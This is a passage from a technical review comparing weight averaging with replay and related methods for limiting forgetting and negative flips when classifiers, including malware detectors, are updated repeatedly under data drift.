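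Their closest equivalent to replay mixed CLIP's original training task into fine-tuning. This beat averaging on a small model they had trained on 15 million captioned pictures, but averaging did at least as well on a model trained on 400 million. The second model was originally trained in batches of about 32,000 pictures, and continuing that training with the much smaller batches that fit on one machine was enough to lower its ImageNet accuracy. Someone running a malware classifier would not face this problem, so the second result is weak evidence against replay.

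In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), a study of video search, protecting general search ability during training again worked about as well as averaging afterwards. One run with a loss term for keeping that ability reached the same point as training without the term and then averaging. The paper's full method beat averaging after plain fine-tuning, but the paper attributes the gain to a different part of the loss, which teaches the model to tell similar videos apart.

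### Negative flips in text classifiers

The CLIP experiments measured only overall accuracy, but Schumann and colleagues also counted negative flips. They used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify voice assistant requests into 60 kinds (the MASSIVE dataset), banking queries into 77 kinds (Banking77) and news articles into four topics (AG News). In their first experiments, the newly labeled data were more random examples from the same categories.

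They compared averaging with retraining from the pretrained model on all the labels, with continued training of the old model on all the labels, and with several methods that restrain continued training, including distillation and EWC. The table gives accuracy and negative flips as percentages of 4,000 test cases, averaged over ten repetitions.

| | MASSIVE | Banking77 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
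| Old + new training labels | 1,000 + 500 | 700 + 300 | 120 + 180 |
| Old model | 81.8 / 0 | 82.8 / 0 | 85.0 / 0 |
| Full retraining | 83.4 / 3.3 | 86.2 / 3.0 | 88.0 / 3.4 |
| Continued training | 83.2 / 2.8 | 86.3 / 1.6 | 88.3 / 2.4 |
| Continued training with distillation | 83.5 / 1.5 | 85.8 / 1.5 | 87.9 / 1.7 |
| Continued training with EWC | 83.3 / 1.6 | 86.1 / 1.2 | 87.9 / 1.6 |
| Continued training, then averaging | 83.4 / 1.4 | 85.5 / 0.8 | 88.0 / 1.5 |

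Compared with full retraining, averaging more than halved the negative flips on all three datasets. Accuracy was the same on two of them and 0.7 points lower on Banking77, a difference within the margin of error. Averaging accounted for only part of the reduction in negative flips. On Banking77, starting from the old weights cut them from 3.0% to 1.6%, and averaging then cut them to 0.8%. On MASSIVE, most of the reduction came from averaging.

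The table also shows that averaging repairs fewer errors than full retraining. On MASSIVE, full retraining gained 1.6 points despite 3.3% negative flips, so it must have repaired 4.9% of cases. The averaged model gained the same 1.6 points with 1.4% negative flips, so it repaired only 3.0%. On Banking77, averaging reduced repairs from 6.4% to 3.5%. Accuracy held up because averaging prevented roughly as many new errors as repairs.

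Distillation and EWC did nearly as well as averaging. Averaging had clearly fewer negative flips than either of them on Banking77, but the differences on the other two datasets were within the margin of error. The gap widened when the researchers pushed for very few flips, with accuracy falling faster under distillation and EWC than under averaging.

### Adding a category

In a second set of experiments, the update introduced categories that the old model had not been trained on. Compared with full retraining, averaging still reduced negative flips from 3.2% to 1.4% on MASSIVE and from 2.8% to 1.0% on Banking77. Another method reached 0.9% on Banking77, so averaging had no clear lead there.

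On AG News, no averaging coefficient that kept accuracy near that of full retraining gave fewer negative flips. The old model classified three topics, and the update added 75 articles on a fourth. Full retraining produced 3.5% negative flips with 87.9% accuracy, and averaging produced 3.6% with 87.6%. Averaging did improve on continued training alone, which had 4.2% negative flips. Distillation, at 3.6%, and EWC, at 4.3%, also had more flips than full retraining.

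*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, offers a possible explanation. Adding categories pushes the existing ones closer together and narrows the margins between them, so a slight shift in a boundary can flip a previously safe case. The paper did not test this on AG News, and the explanation is incomplete, since the updates to MASSIVE and Banking77 added more categories. The new category in AG News was larger, however, and a large new category can border on many existing cases. This fourth topic made up a quarter of the test articles, compared with 19% for all 13 new categories in MASSIVE and 7% for all seven in Banking77.

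Small coefficients are also risky when an update adds categories. The old model has learned nothing about them, and Schumann and colleagues found that accuracy on the new categories fell rapidly to zero once the old weights dominated the average. A coefficient of 0.2, which would be cautious for an ordinary update, could leave the classifier unable to recognise the new category. This risk applies to detectors that name malware families, but not to those that only separate malware from goodware.

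These experiments used label counts that an expert team could supply in a few days, which makes them more relevant to the malware setting than the CLIP results. But they differ from that setting because every new model also trained on the old labels, and the researchers chose α using a further 150 to 500 labelled cases. There was also no drift when they added data without new categories, because the new cases came from the same source as the old. The results show that averaging can reduce negative flips when combined with complete replay, but not that it can replace replay.

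### Recent tests on image classifiers

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeats the CLIP result with a newer model of the same type. The model was fine-tuned on photographs of 200 bird species, and its older ability was tested on a different bird collection. One fine-tuned version had P1 scores of 91.1 on the training species and 71.6 on the other collection. Averaging at α = 0.5 raised these to 91.5 and 82.3. For a second version, trained differently, averaging raised the score from 91.2 to 91.5 on the training species and from 76.0 to 82.0 on the other collection. The paper used averaging to test whether the model's loss of general ability was reversible, and most of the evidence indicates that it was.

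It is less clear whether averaging helps when the old model is poor at the task. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) tested α = 0.5 on two datasets after several kinds of fine-tuning. CLIP already does well on DomainNet, which contains pictures in several styles, and averaging improved every baseline there. On wildlife camera pictures, where CLIP starts out weak, the baselines did better without averaging. The paper's explanation is that averaging relies on a strong original model.

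Earlier experiments with wildlife pictures had the opposite result. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, CLIP began with an F1 score of 15.5% on cameras absent from the training data. Fine-tuning raised it to 39.9%, and averaging at α = 0.5 raised it to 46.1%. Singh and colleagues also found that averaging helped on new cameras, with far fewer images. Averaging can therefore help even when the starting model is weak, and the outcome probably also depends on the model and the fine-tuning method. An operator can guard against cases where averaging hurts by including α = 1 among the candidates.

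*Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) averaged a fine-tuned speech recogniser with its original version, using five coefficients from 0.3 to 0.7. On the main held-out recordings, the error rate rose steadily as the weights moved back toward the original, and the fine-tuned model without averaging (α = 1) had the lowest error rate. An earlier average in the same project had combined two fine-tuned models, so it had not moved the weights back toward the original. Operators should therefore check which two sets of weights they are averaging, especially when they store many versions.

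### A test on navigation

The strongest negative result comes from outside classification. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images in text. They trained it to find routes through a grid using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours the successful ones. They then averaged the trained model with the original. Their ten tests of older abilities included CountBenchQA, which asks the model to count objects, and RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

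| Model | Navigation | CountBenchQA | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (α = 0) | 3.5 | 82.5 | 58.4 |
| α = 0.2 | 12.5 | 82.3 | 57.4 |
| α = 0.4 | 19.9 | 82.1 | 51.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 38.3 |
| α = 0.6 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 57.6 |
| α = 0.8 | 65.6 | 72.5 | 59.1 |
| Trained (α = 1) | 78.7 | 71.3 | 59.2 |
| CFA | 87.0 | 79.6 | 57.1 |

The interpolated model learned little navigation up to α = 0.4. The best interpolated model scored 71.5%, below the fully trained model, and most of the drop in counting had already happened by that point. At α = 0.4, the interpolated model scored below the 33.6% expected from picking one of the two original models at random for each question. At α = 0.6, it scored well above the 48.6% expected from random picking.

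The damage on RealWorldQA was of a different kind. The models at both ends of the interpolation line scored between 58% and 60%, but the midpoint scored 38.3%, a drop several times the margin of error. This looks like a loss barrier, and it occurred at the coefficient that WiSE-FT recommends as a default. An operator who tested only navigation and counting would have missed it.

The rival method is content-free anchoring (CFA). Before training, CFA runs the original model on 1,280 sequences of random tokens, the units of text that the model reads, and stores a summary of its predictions. During training, it penalizes changes to those predictions, which adds about 11% to the time for each step. CFA beat every average on navigation and kept more of the counting ability than any average that had learned to navigate reasonably well.

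Several features of this test limit how far its results apply to classifiers. A navigation answer is a sequence of moves, and one wrong move can make the whole route fail. A model that gets each move right 80% of the time completes 11% of ten-move routes, and at 95% it completes 60%. Gradual improvement on single moves can therefore look like a sudden jump in the final score. A classifier gives one answer per case, so its accuracy should change more gradually with α. The original model was also almost useless at navigation, whereas a deployed detector usually still gets most new files right. The averaging results come from one model size and one task. The barrier on RealWorldQA is a more widely applicable warning, because any network can have such a barrier.

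Kumar and colleagues ran a small experiment on a classifier, though without weight interpolation. They trained a three-layer network to recognise clothing with 88.7% accuracy, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to tell odd digits from even ones. Accuracy on clothing fell to 16.7%. With penalties on how far the weights moved, it was still only 18.1%. Storing real clothing pictures and penalising changes in the network's answers to them kept accuracy at 86.6%, and doing the same with random inputs kept it at 86.4%.

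The failure of the movement penalties suggests that averaging may also fail in small networks, since both methods limit how far the weights move regardless of how the network's behavior changes. But the penalties were tested under harsher conditions. The network trained on 60,000 digits for 20 passes, which gave it far more opportunity to forget than a brief run on 80 labels would.

Random inputs need no archive, so they might appeal to an operator who has deleted the old files. But according to Kumar and colleagues' analysis, random inputs can protect abilities that have little to do with the new task, while protecting abilities close to it requires real examples. Detecting old malware is closely related to detecting new malware, so a sample of stored files would probably protect a detector better.

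## Results when updates are repeated as data change

Small accuracy losses can accumulate over repeated updates even when each update passes every test. Suppose an operator accepts any update that lowers accuracy on old cases by less than one point compared with the model currently in use. Twelve monthly updates could each lose 0.9 points and pass, leaving the model 10.8 points less accurate on those cases after a year. The operator can prevent this by comparing each candidate with the best earlier version instead of the latest one.

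Most experiments on repeated updates use a sequence of separate tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and then handwritten digits. The order of the tasks is arbitrary, and the answers to earlier tasks stay correct. A malware detector, by contrast, does the same task every month on new files, and some of its old answers become wrong. These experiments therefore test how well averaging limits forgetting, but not whether the model adapts fast enough to drift or drops rules that no longer hold.

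### Sequences of image tasks

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on their nine new tasks one after another, starting each round from the latest merged model. They tried three random orders and scored each model by the average of its accuracy on old tasks and on new ones. For a small version of CLIP, plain fine-tuning ended 4.6 points below the original model, while averaging the weights after each task ended 11 points above it.

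Some forgetting remained after averaging. Training on all nine datasets at once gave better results on average, although the gap was smaller for larger models. The method did not train on old data, but choosing α still required labelled test cases from every task so far.

In the results from Lubana and colleagues given earlier, replay was more accurate than averaging after every step. Those results came from a single pass through each task's data, in sequences of 10 to 32 tasks. Longer training nearly closed the gap on CIFAR-100 but not on the flower photographs. The table gives average accuracy and average forgetting, in percentage points, after 30 passes.

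| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Oxford Flowers, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.7 / 8.0 | 49.9 / 11.8 |
| Averaging by relative importance, from EWC's scores | 66.3 / 0.2 | 61.3 / 1.1 |
| Replay | 66.8 / 1.6 | 69.4 / 3.0 |

The two figures in a cell add up to the best accuracy reached on each task, averaged over the tasks. On the flower photographs, this sum is 72.4% with replay and 62.4% with averaging. Averaging fell behind there because it learned less rather than forgetting more.

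### Averaging combined with replay

Lubana and colleagues gave each task its own output layer, so the network only had to choose among that task's classes. Kozal and colleagues used a harder test, with one output layer for every class seen so far. On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, plain fine-tuning ended at 9.1% accuracy, close to the 10% maximum for a network that correctly classifies only images from the latest task.

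The method stores 500 old images and replays them while training on each new task. It then aligns the units of the old and new networks and averages their weights. The table shows final accuracy in per cent for five kinds of replay, before and after adding the averaging step.

| Replay method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER: random stored images | 53.2 → 62.8 | 22.5 → 40.3 | 6.4 → 11.7 |
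| MIR: stored images that the update would harm most | 48.2 → 73.1 | 22.0 → 40.1 | 6.3 → 19.8 |
| DER++: also matches the network's earlier outputs | 70.1 → 71.8 | 36.6 → 38.2 | 13.5 → 16.6 |
| ER-ACE: changes the loss to protect old classes | 70.6 → 64.2 | 37.8 → 37.0 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| BIC: corrects bias in the last layer | 69.6 → 51.2 | 37.6 → 39.5 | 7.1 → 7.4 |

Averaging greatly improved the two simplest kinds of replay, but it added little to DER++ and lowered BIC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 18 points. Kozal and colleagues explain that the more elaborate methods already restrict how much the network learns from a new task, and averaging removes some of what it learned. None of the combinations came close to training on all the data at once, which reached 91.8%, 70.5% and 58.3%.

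They also varied the mixing coefficient, with and without replay. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on all classes, then on the last task. The figures are consistent with the CIFAR-100 results above.

| α | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 34.8 / 83.9 | 9.0 / 88.3 |
| 0.7 | 40.0 / 72.2 | not tested |
| 0.6 | 42.0 / 44.6 | not tested |
| 0.5 | 40.3 / 16.3 | 9.9 / 85.7 |
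| 0.4 | not tested | 11.7 / 81.1 |
| 0.3 | not tested | 16.4 / 62.2 |
| 0.2 | not tested | 8.9 / 3.1 |

Without replay, no coefficient worked well. At α = 0.5 the network forgot nearly everything but the last task, and at α = 0.2 it barely learned the last task. These runs still used stored images, which the method needs to align the units and recalculate the network's normalisation statistics, but did not train on them.

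The coefficient α that was best at a single merge did not give the best accuracy at the end of the sequence. Kozal and colleagues therefore warn against choosing α only by performance on the tasks seen so far. A weekly search for the best α has the same weakness, because each choice also changes the model that later updates start from.

In Kozal and colleagues' experiments, each update contained only new classes, so the model could lower its training loss by never predicting an old class. A malware detector should forget less if the expert labels both malware and goodware every month.

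### SFA and replay in language models

The results for SFA, which averages several times during each task, are more favourable to averaging alone. Kleiman and colleagues tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3 family of language models. The models learned four tasks in turn: sorting encyclopedia entries by type, product reviews by sentiment, questions by topic and news articles by topic.

The experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained all the weights and compared SFA with replay from a store of 500 examples. After the first task, old examples made up about 10% of the training text.

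| Method | Final average accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SFA | 78.4% | 117.5 s |
| Replay | 78.8% | 133.0 s |
| SFA and replay | 79.8% | 130.7 s |

The difference of 0.4 points between SFA and replay is smaller than the variation between runs. Combining them improved on replay alone by one point and took about the same time.

For larger models, Kleiman and colleagues trained adapters, which are small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Each task had 1,000 training examples, and replay stored 20 examples from each earlier task. With 14 billion parameters, SFA reached 79.9%, compared with 78.6% for replay and 79.6% for Lookahead. Swapping the second and third tasks left SFA at 79.9% but raised replay to 79.6%, so the order of the tasks mattered about as much as the choice of method. Plain fine-tuning reached 79.0% in the swapped order.

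SFA's advantage also depended on model size. AIMMerging combines repeated averaging with replay and adjusts both during training. SFA scored 2.7 points below it with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.4 below with 8 billion and one point above with 14 billion. The difference narrowed again at 32 billion. If the trend continued at smaller sizes, replay would be the safer choice for a malware network with a few million weights, but such a network is about 700 times smaller than the smallest model tested.

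Some of the size effect may come from using the same settings for every model size. When the researchers tuned the coefficient for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Lookahead with adapters reached 76.7%, compared with 75.5% for the untuned combination of SFA and replay.

### Trading retention for learning

Kleiman and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-1.7B, previously trained on mathematics, on three legal classification tasks. They varied SFA's total strength, the combined pull of its four averages toward the old weights, and the proportion of old mathematics examples in replay. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

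| Method | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Before legal training | 74.8 | 35.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning, tuned learning rate | 70.9 | 90.2 |
| One average after training, α = 0.5 | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| SFA, strength 0.25 | 69.9 | 91.2 |
| SFA, strength 0.50 | 72.3 | 90.4 |
| SFA, strength 0.75 | 73.0 | 88.1 |
| SFA, strength 0.90 | 74.4 | 81.0 |
| SFA, strength 0.99 | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| Replay, 1% of training text | 74.5 | 89.7 |
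| Replay, 5% | 74.9 | 89.0 |
| Replay, 10% | 75.8 | 88.8 |

SFA, which averages weights during training, worked better than averaging once at the end. At a strength of 0.50, it retained as much mathematics as the single average and scored two points higher on law. Its lead over well-tuned plain fine-tuning was small, and with two more runs it shrank to 0.7 points on mathematics and 0.1 on law.

Replay was clearly better when keeping the old ability mattered most. Replay at 1% beat SFA at strengths of 0.75 and 0.90 on both subjects. The old examples counted for more than the 1% suggests. Legal answers are short and mathematics answers are long, so the old examples supplied about 11% of the answer words scored during training.

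The average over the three law tasks also hides a serious failure on one of them. Accuracy on the terms-of-service task fell to 80.3% at a strength of 0.90 and to 30.0% at 0.99. An operator who uses a strong pull toward old weights should check each new kind of case separately.

The 500 mathematics examples used for replay took up about 0.4 megabytes, while SFA's extra copy of the weights takes up 6.9 gigabytes for a model of this size. Storage is therefore a weak reason to prefer averaging over replay. Privacy rules or contracts that require old data to be deleted are better reasons.

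### Which weights to start from

Over a series of updates, the operator has to decide where each round of training starts. Ilharco and colleagues trained a separate model for each task from the original CLIP and then averaged all of them. This did worse than updating one model step by step.

Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They updated CLIP over sequences of 20 to 100 tasks built from 41 datasets and used another 22 datasets to measure how well it kept its general ability. Starting every update from the original weights and merging all the results did worse than simple replay, whichever merging formula they used. Elaborate formulas were at best slightly better than a weighted average, especially over long sequences. The choice of starting weights and models to combine for deployment mattered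 more than the formula.

One explanation, from *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners* (Marouf, Roy and colleagues, 2023), is that models trained separately from the original weights can have a loss barrier between them. Their method, CoMA, therefore replaces the original model in the basic update rule with the last merged model. It starts each task from that model and averages the result with it.

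Setting α to 1/t at update t gives the plain average of all the models trained so far, like Huszár's rule of equal influence. Marouf and colleagues found that a constant α, which favours recent models, could work better. They reason that the latest trained model already contains much of the earlier learning, because its training started from the previous average.

CoFiMA, a variant of CoMA, weights each parameter by its Fisher information for the old and new tasks. The CoFiMA paper reports that the method outperformed CoMA and earlier methods on standard tests with large pretrained networks. Schumann and colleagues' mixed results with Fisher weighting came from single updates with full replay, so they don't directly contradict this finding. CoFiMA's tests added new classes at each step, and none followed one task over time.

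### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

The averaging formula shows how repeated updates respond to drift. Suppose each round of training reaches the best weights for its own data, and the operator then averages them with the last deployed weights. The weights deployed before a sudden change in the data keep a share of (1 − α)^n after n updates. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) derives the same expression for running statistics of a data stream.

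Incremental drift moves the best weights a little at a time. If they move at a steady rate, the merged weights trail them by a constant distance, (1 − α)/α times the movement per update. If the random errors in different batches of labels are independent, the variance they cause in the merged weights settles at α/(2 − α) of its value without averaging.

| α | Updates until the old share halves | Lag under steady drift, in updates | Remaining error variance |
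|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 1 | none needed | 0 | 100% |

Suppose the best value of a weight moves by 0.2 per update and each batch's error has a variance of 0.5. Over a long series of updates, the expected squared error is then 3.27 at α = 0.1, 0.31 at α = 0.3, 0.21 at α = 0.5 and 0.50 at α = 1. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore does far worse here than no averaging (α = 1), although it seems cautious for a single update.

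When labels are plentiful, random error is small, so there is less reason to average. *Time-Varying Propensity Score to Bridge the Gap between the Past and Present* (2022) simulates inputs whose mean moves steadily, with 2,000 labelled cases at each step. Training only on recent data and fine-tuning on it both performed about as well as possible, because the next test cases resembled the latest training cases more than older ones.

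In gradual drift, old and new patterns coexist while the new one becomes more common. Old weights remain useful during the transition, so a pull toward them does less harm than it does after a sudden change. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) addresses a similar choice by weighting the training data. Its procedure ranges from using all past data equally, through favouring recent data, to using only the most recent. The corresponding settings in weight averaging are α = 1/t, a constant α and α = 1. Weighting the data directly gives finer control but requires storing past data.

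In recurring drift, an earlier pattern returns. Simple averaging cannot recognise it, so the model has to relearn whatever part of the pattern has faded. *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse* (2018) keeps earlier models and weights each one by how well it suits the current data. In an artificial stream with repeating rules, three of the seven earlier models had been trained under the current rule, and these received most of the weight. An operator of a malware classifier who stores old versions for rollback could likewise test them on new labels when an old malware family reappears, though a few labels would distinguish only versions that perform very differently.

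### When old weights preserve outdated rules

Averaging does harm when the old answer has become wrong. In the earlier example, a company reclassifies contact-harvesting apps as malware. Suppose the old weights give a typical app of this type a score of −3, and training on the new labels raises the score to +3 at every update. With α = 0.3, the merged score is −1.2 after the first update and 0.06 after the second, so the detector misses the app until the second update. If the operator always averages with the original weights instead of the last deployed ones, the score stays at −1.2 and the detector never flags the app.

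Tests on old cases can make this worse. If the archive still labels contact-harvesting apps as harmless, every improvement on them counts as forgetting, and the operator will choose a smaller α. Replay from the same archive also teaches the outdated rule, but the operator can relabel or delete the affected files and retrain, whereas no simple operation removes one rule from a set of old weights. Task sequences don't measure this advantage of replay because their old labels never become wrong.

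### Tests on data in time order

Sanders and Harang come closest to testing weight interpolation on malware in time order. They trained a detector on five months of data, updated it in each of the next four months, and tested it on all nine months plus three later ones. Their method penalized changes to all weights equally, which, with plain gradient steps, amounts to averaging the new weights with the old ones after every step. This method never matched full retraining.

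EWC did somewhat better than the uniform penalty, and replay did better than either. Replay worked best when the old files were added to the new ones instead of replacing some of them. Adding as many old files as new ones doubled the training time. Combined with EWC, this version almost matched retraining on all the data. Each month supplied about four million training files, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods would compare with only 80 labels to train on.

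Sanders and Harang also report very poor results for "model averaging". They trained a separate model on each month's data and averaged the models' predictions, not their weights.

Amalapuram and colleagues studied a setting closer to an analyst's situation. Their system, SEED, starts from data in which only 20% of files have labels, then asks an analyst to label the most unfamiliar files in each later period. It trains on these files together with stored examples. On a year of Windows malware, SEED scored 0.81 over the test months on a measure that combines precision and detection rate, compared with 0.61 for an earlier method given the same partial labels. On Android apps, the scores were 0.86 and 0.78. These gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much replaying stored examples contributed.

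SEED also waits before adding new files to its store, because malware labels often change soon after a file appears. Replay would otherwise repeat an early mistake at every update. With weight averaging, a wrong label can likewise influence the deployed weights long after the operator has corrected it.

Weights can also be averaged during online learning, in which the model trains on a continuous stream of small batches. *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles* (2023) trains a model with a replay method such as ER or MIR and updates a moving average of its weights after every training step. This average is used in place of a collection of models from different times, which would take far more memory. The paper does not test averaging without replay.

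### Alternatives closer to deployment

Some systems update deployed models by other methods. Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, monitored the computer services behind an automated parking system. A neural network chose which of several fault detectors to apply to each service. After a real software update changed the services' behaviour, the F1 score fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining the network on batches of 60% new and 40% old data raised the score to 0.65 on new data, and the score on old data was 0.69.

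This result shows that replay can help a system recover from a sudden change without visible forgetting. The test covered one change in one system, and the researchers simulated the expert with correct labels. A real expert would make mistakes and leave many alarms unchecked. The system treats unchecked alarms as false during retraining, so it could learn to ignore real faults if the expert is too busy to check them.

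*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) automates the monitoring and updating of medical image classifiers. It fine-tunes a model when any performance measure falls by more than 5%, which happened for eight of 18 models. It limits forgetting by penalizing changes from the previous weights. In the most striking chest X-ray case, the detection rate for one class had fallen by 40.6%, and fine-tuning brought every measure to within about 2% of its original level. Another X-ray model recovered only partly.

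Only the dataset of chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart was split by time. The other four datasets were split at random, so the declines on them came from sampling or unstable models, not drift. Tzanis and Klontzas did not directly evaluate forgetting, so the value of the anchoring penalty is unknown. They note that hospitals often lack the prompt, correct labels that the system needs to detect a decline.

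An operator can also switch between models instead of merging them. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later*, combined a general language model with a small classifier trained on expert labels. The language model did better at the start and just after a change in the data, when the classifier had few relevant labels, and the classifier overtook it as labels accumulated. In tests with simulated drift on two mental health datasets, an automatic switch chose the better model 96–98% of the time, and the combination beat either model alone. The small classifier doesn't have to adapt immediately under this approach, but the operator needs a second model that can already do the task. General language models suit legal or medical text better than a malware detector's numeric inputs.

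### The untested combination

A brief search found no study that combines few expert labels, drift over time and weight interpolation.

| Study | Few labels per update | Data in time order | Weight interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, 25 | No | Yes, in the last layer |
| Kleiman and colleagues | No, 1,000 or more | No | Yes |
| Kozal and colleagues | No | No | Yes, with replay |
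| Sanders and Harang | No, about four million | Yes | No, a penalty on weight changes |
| Amalapuram and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, replay |
| Tzanis and Klontzas | No | One dataset of five | No, a penalty on weight changes |

An operator with a dated archive could run the missing experiment by training a detector on the first year, then updating it month by month through the next year with only as many labels as an expert could have supplied. Plain fine-tuning at a well-chosen learning rate, averaging, replay, and averaging with replay would receive the same labels. Testing each version on past months, the current month and the following month would measure forgetting, learning and readiness for further drift, respectively.
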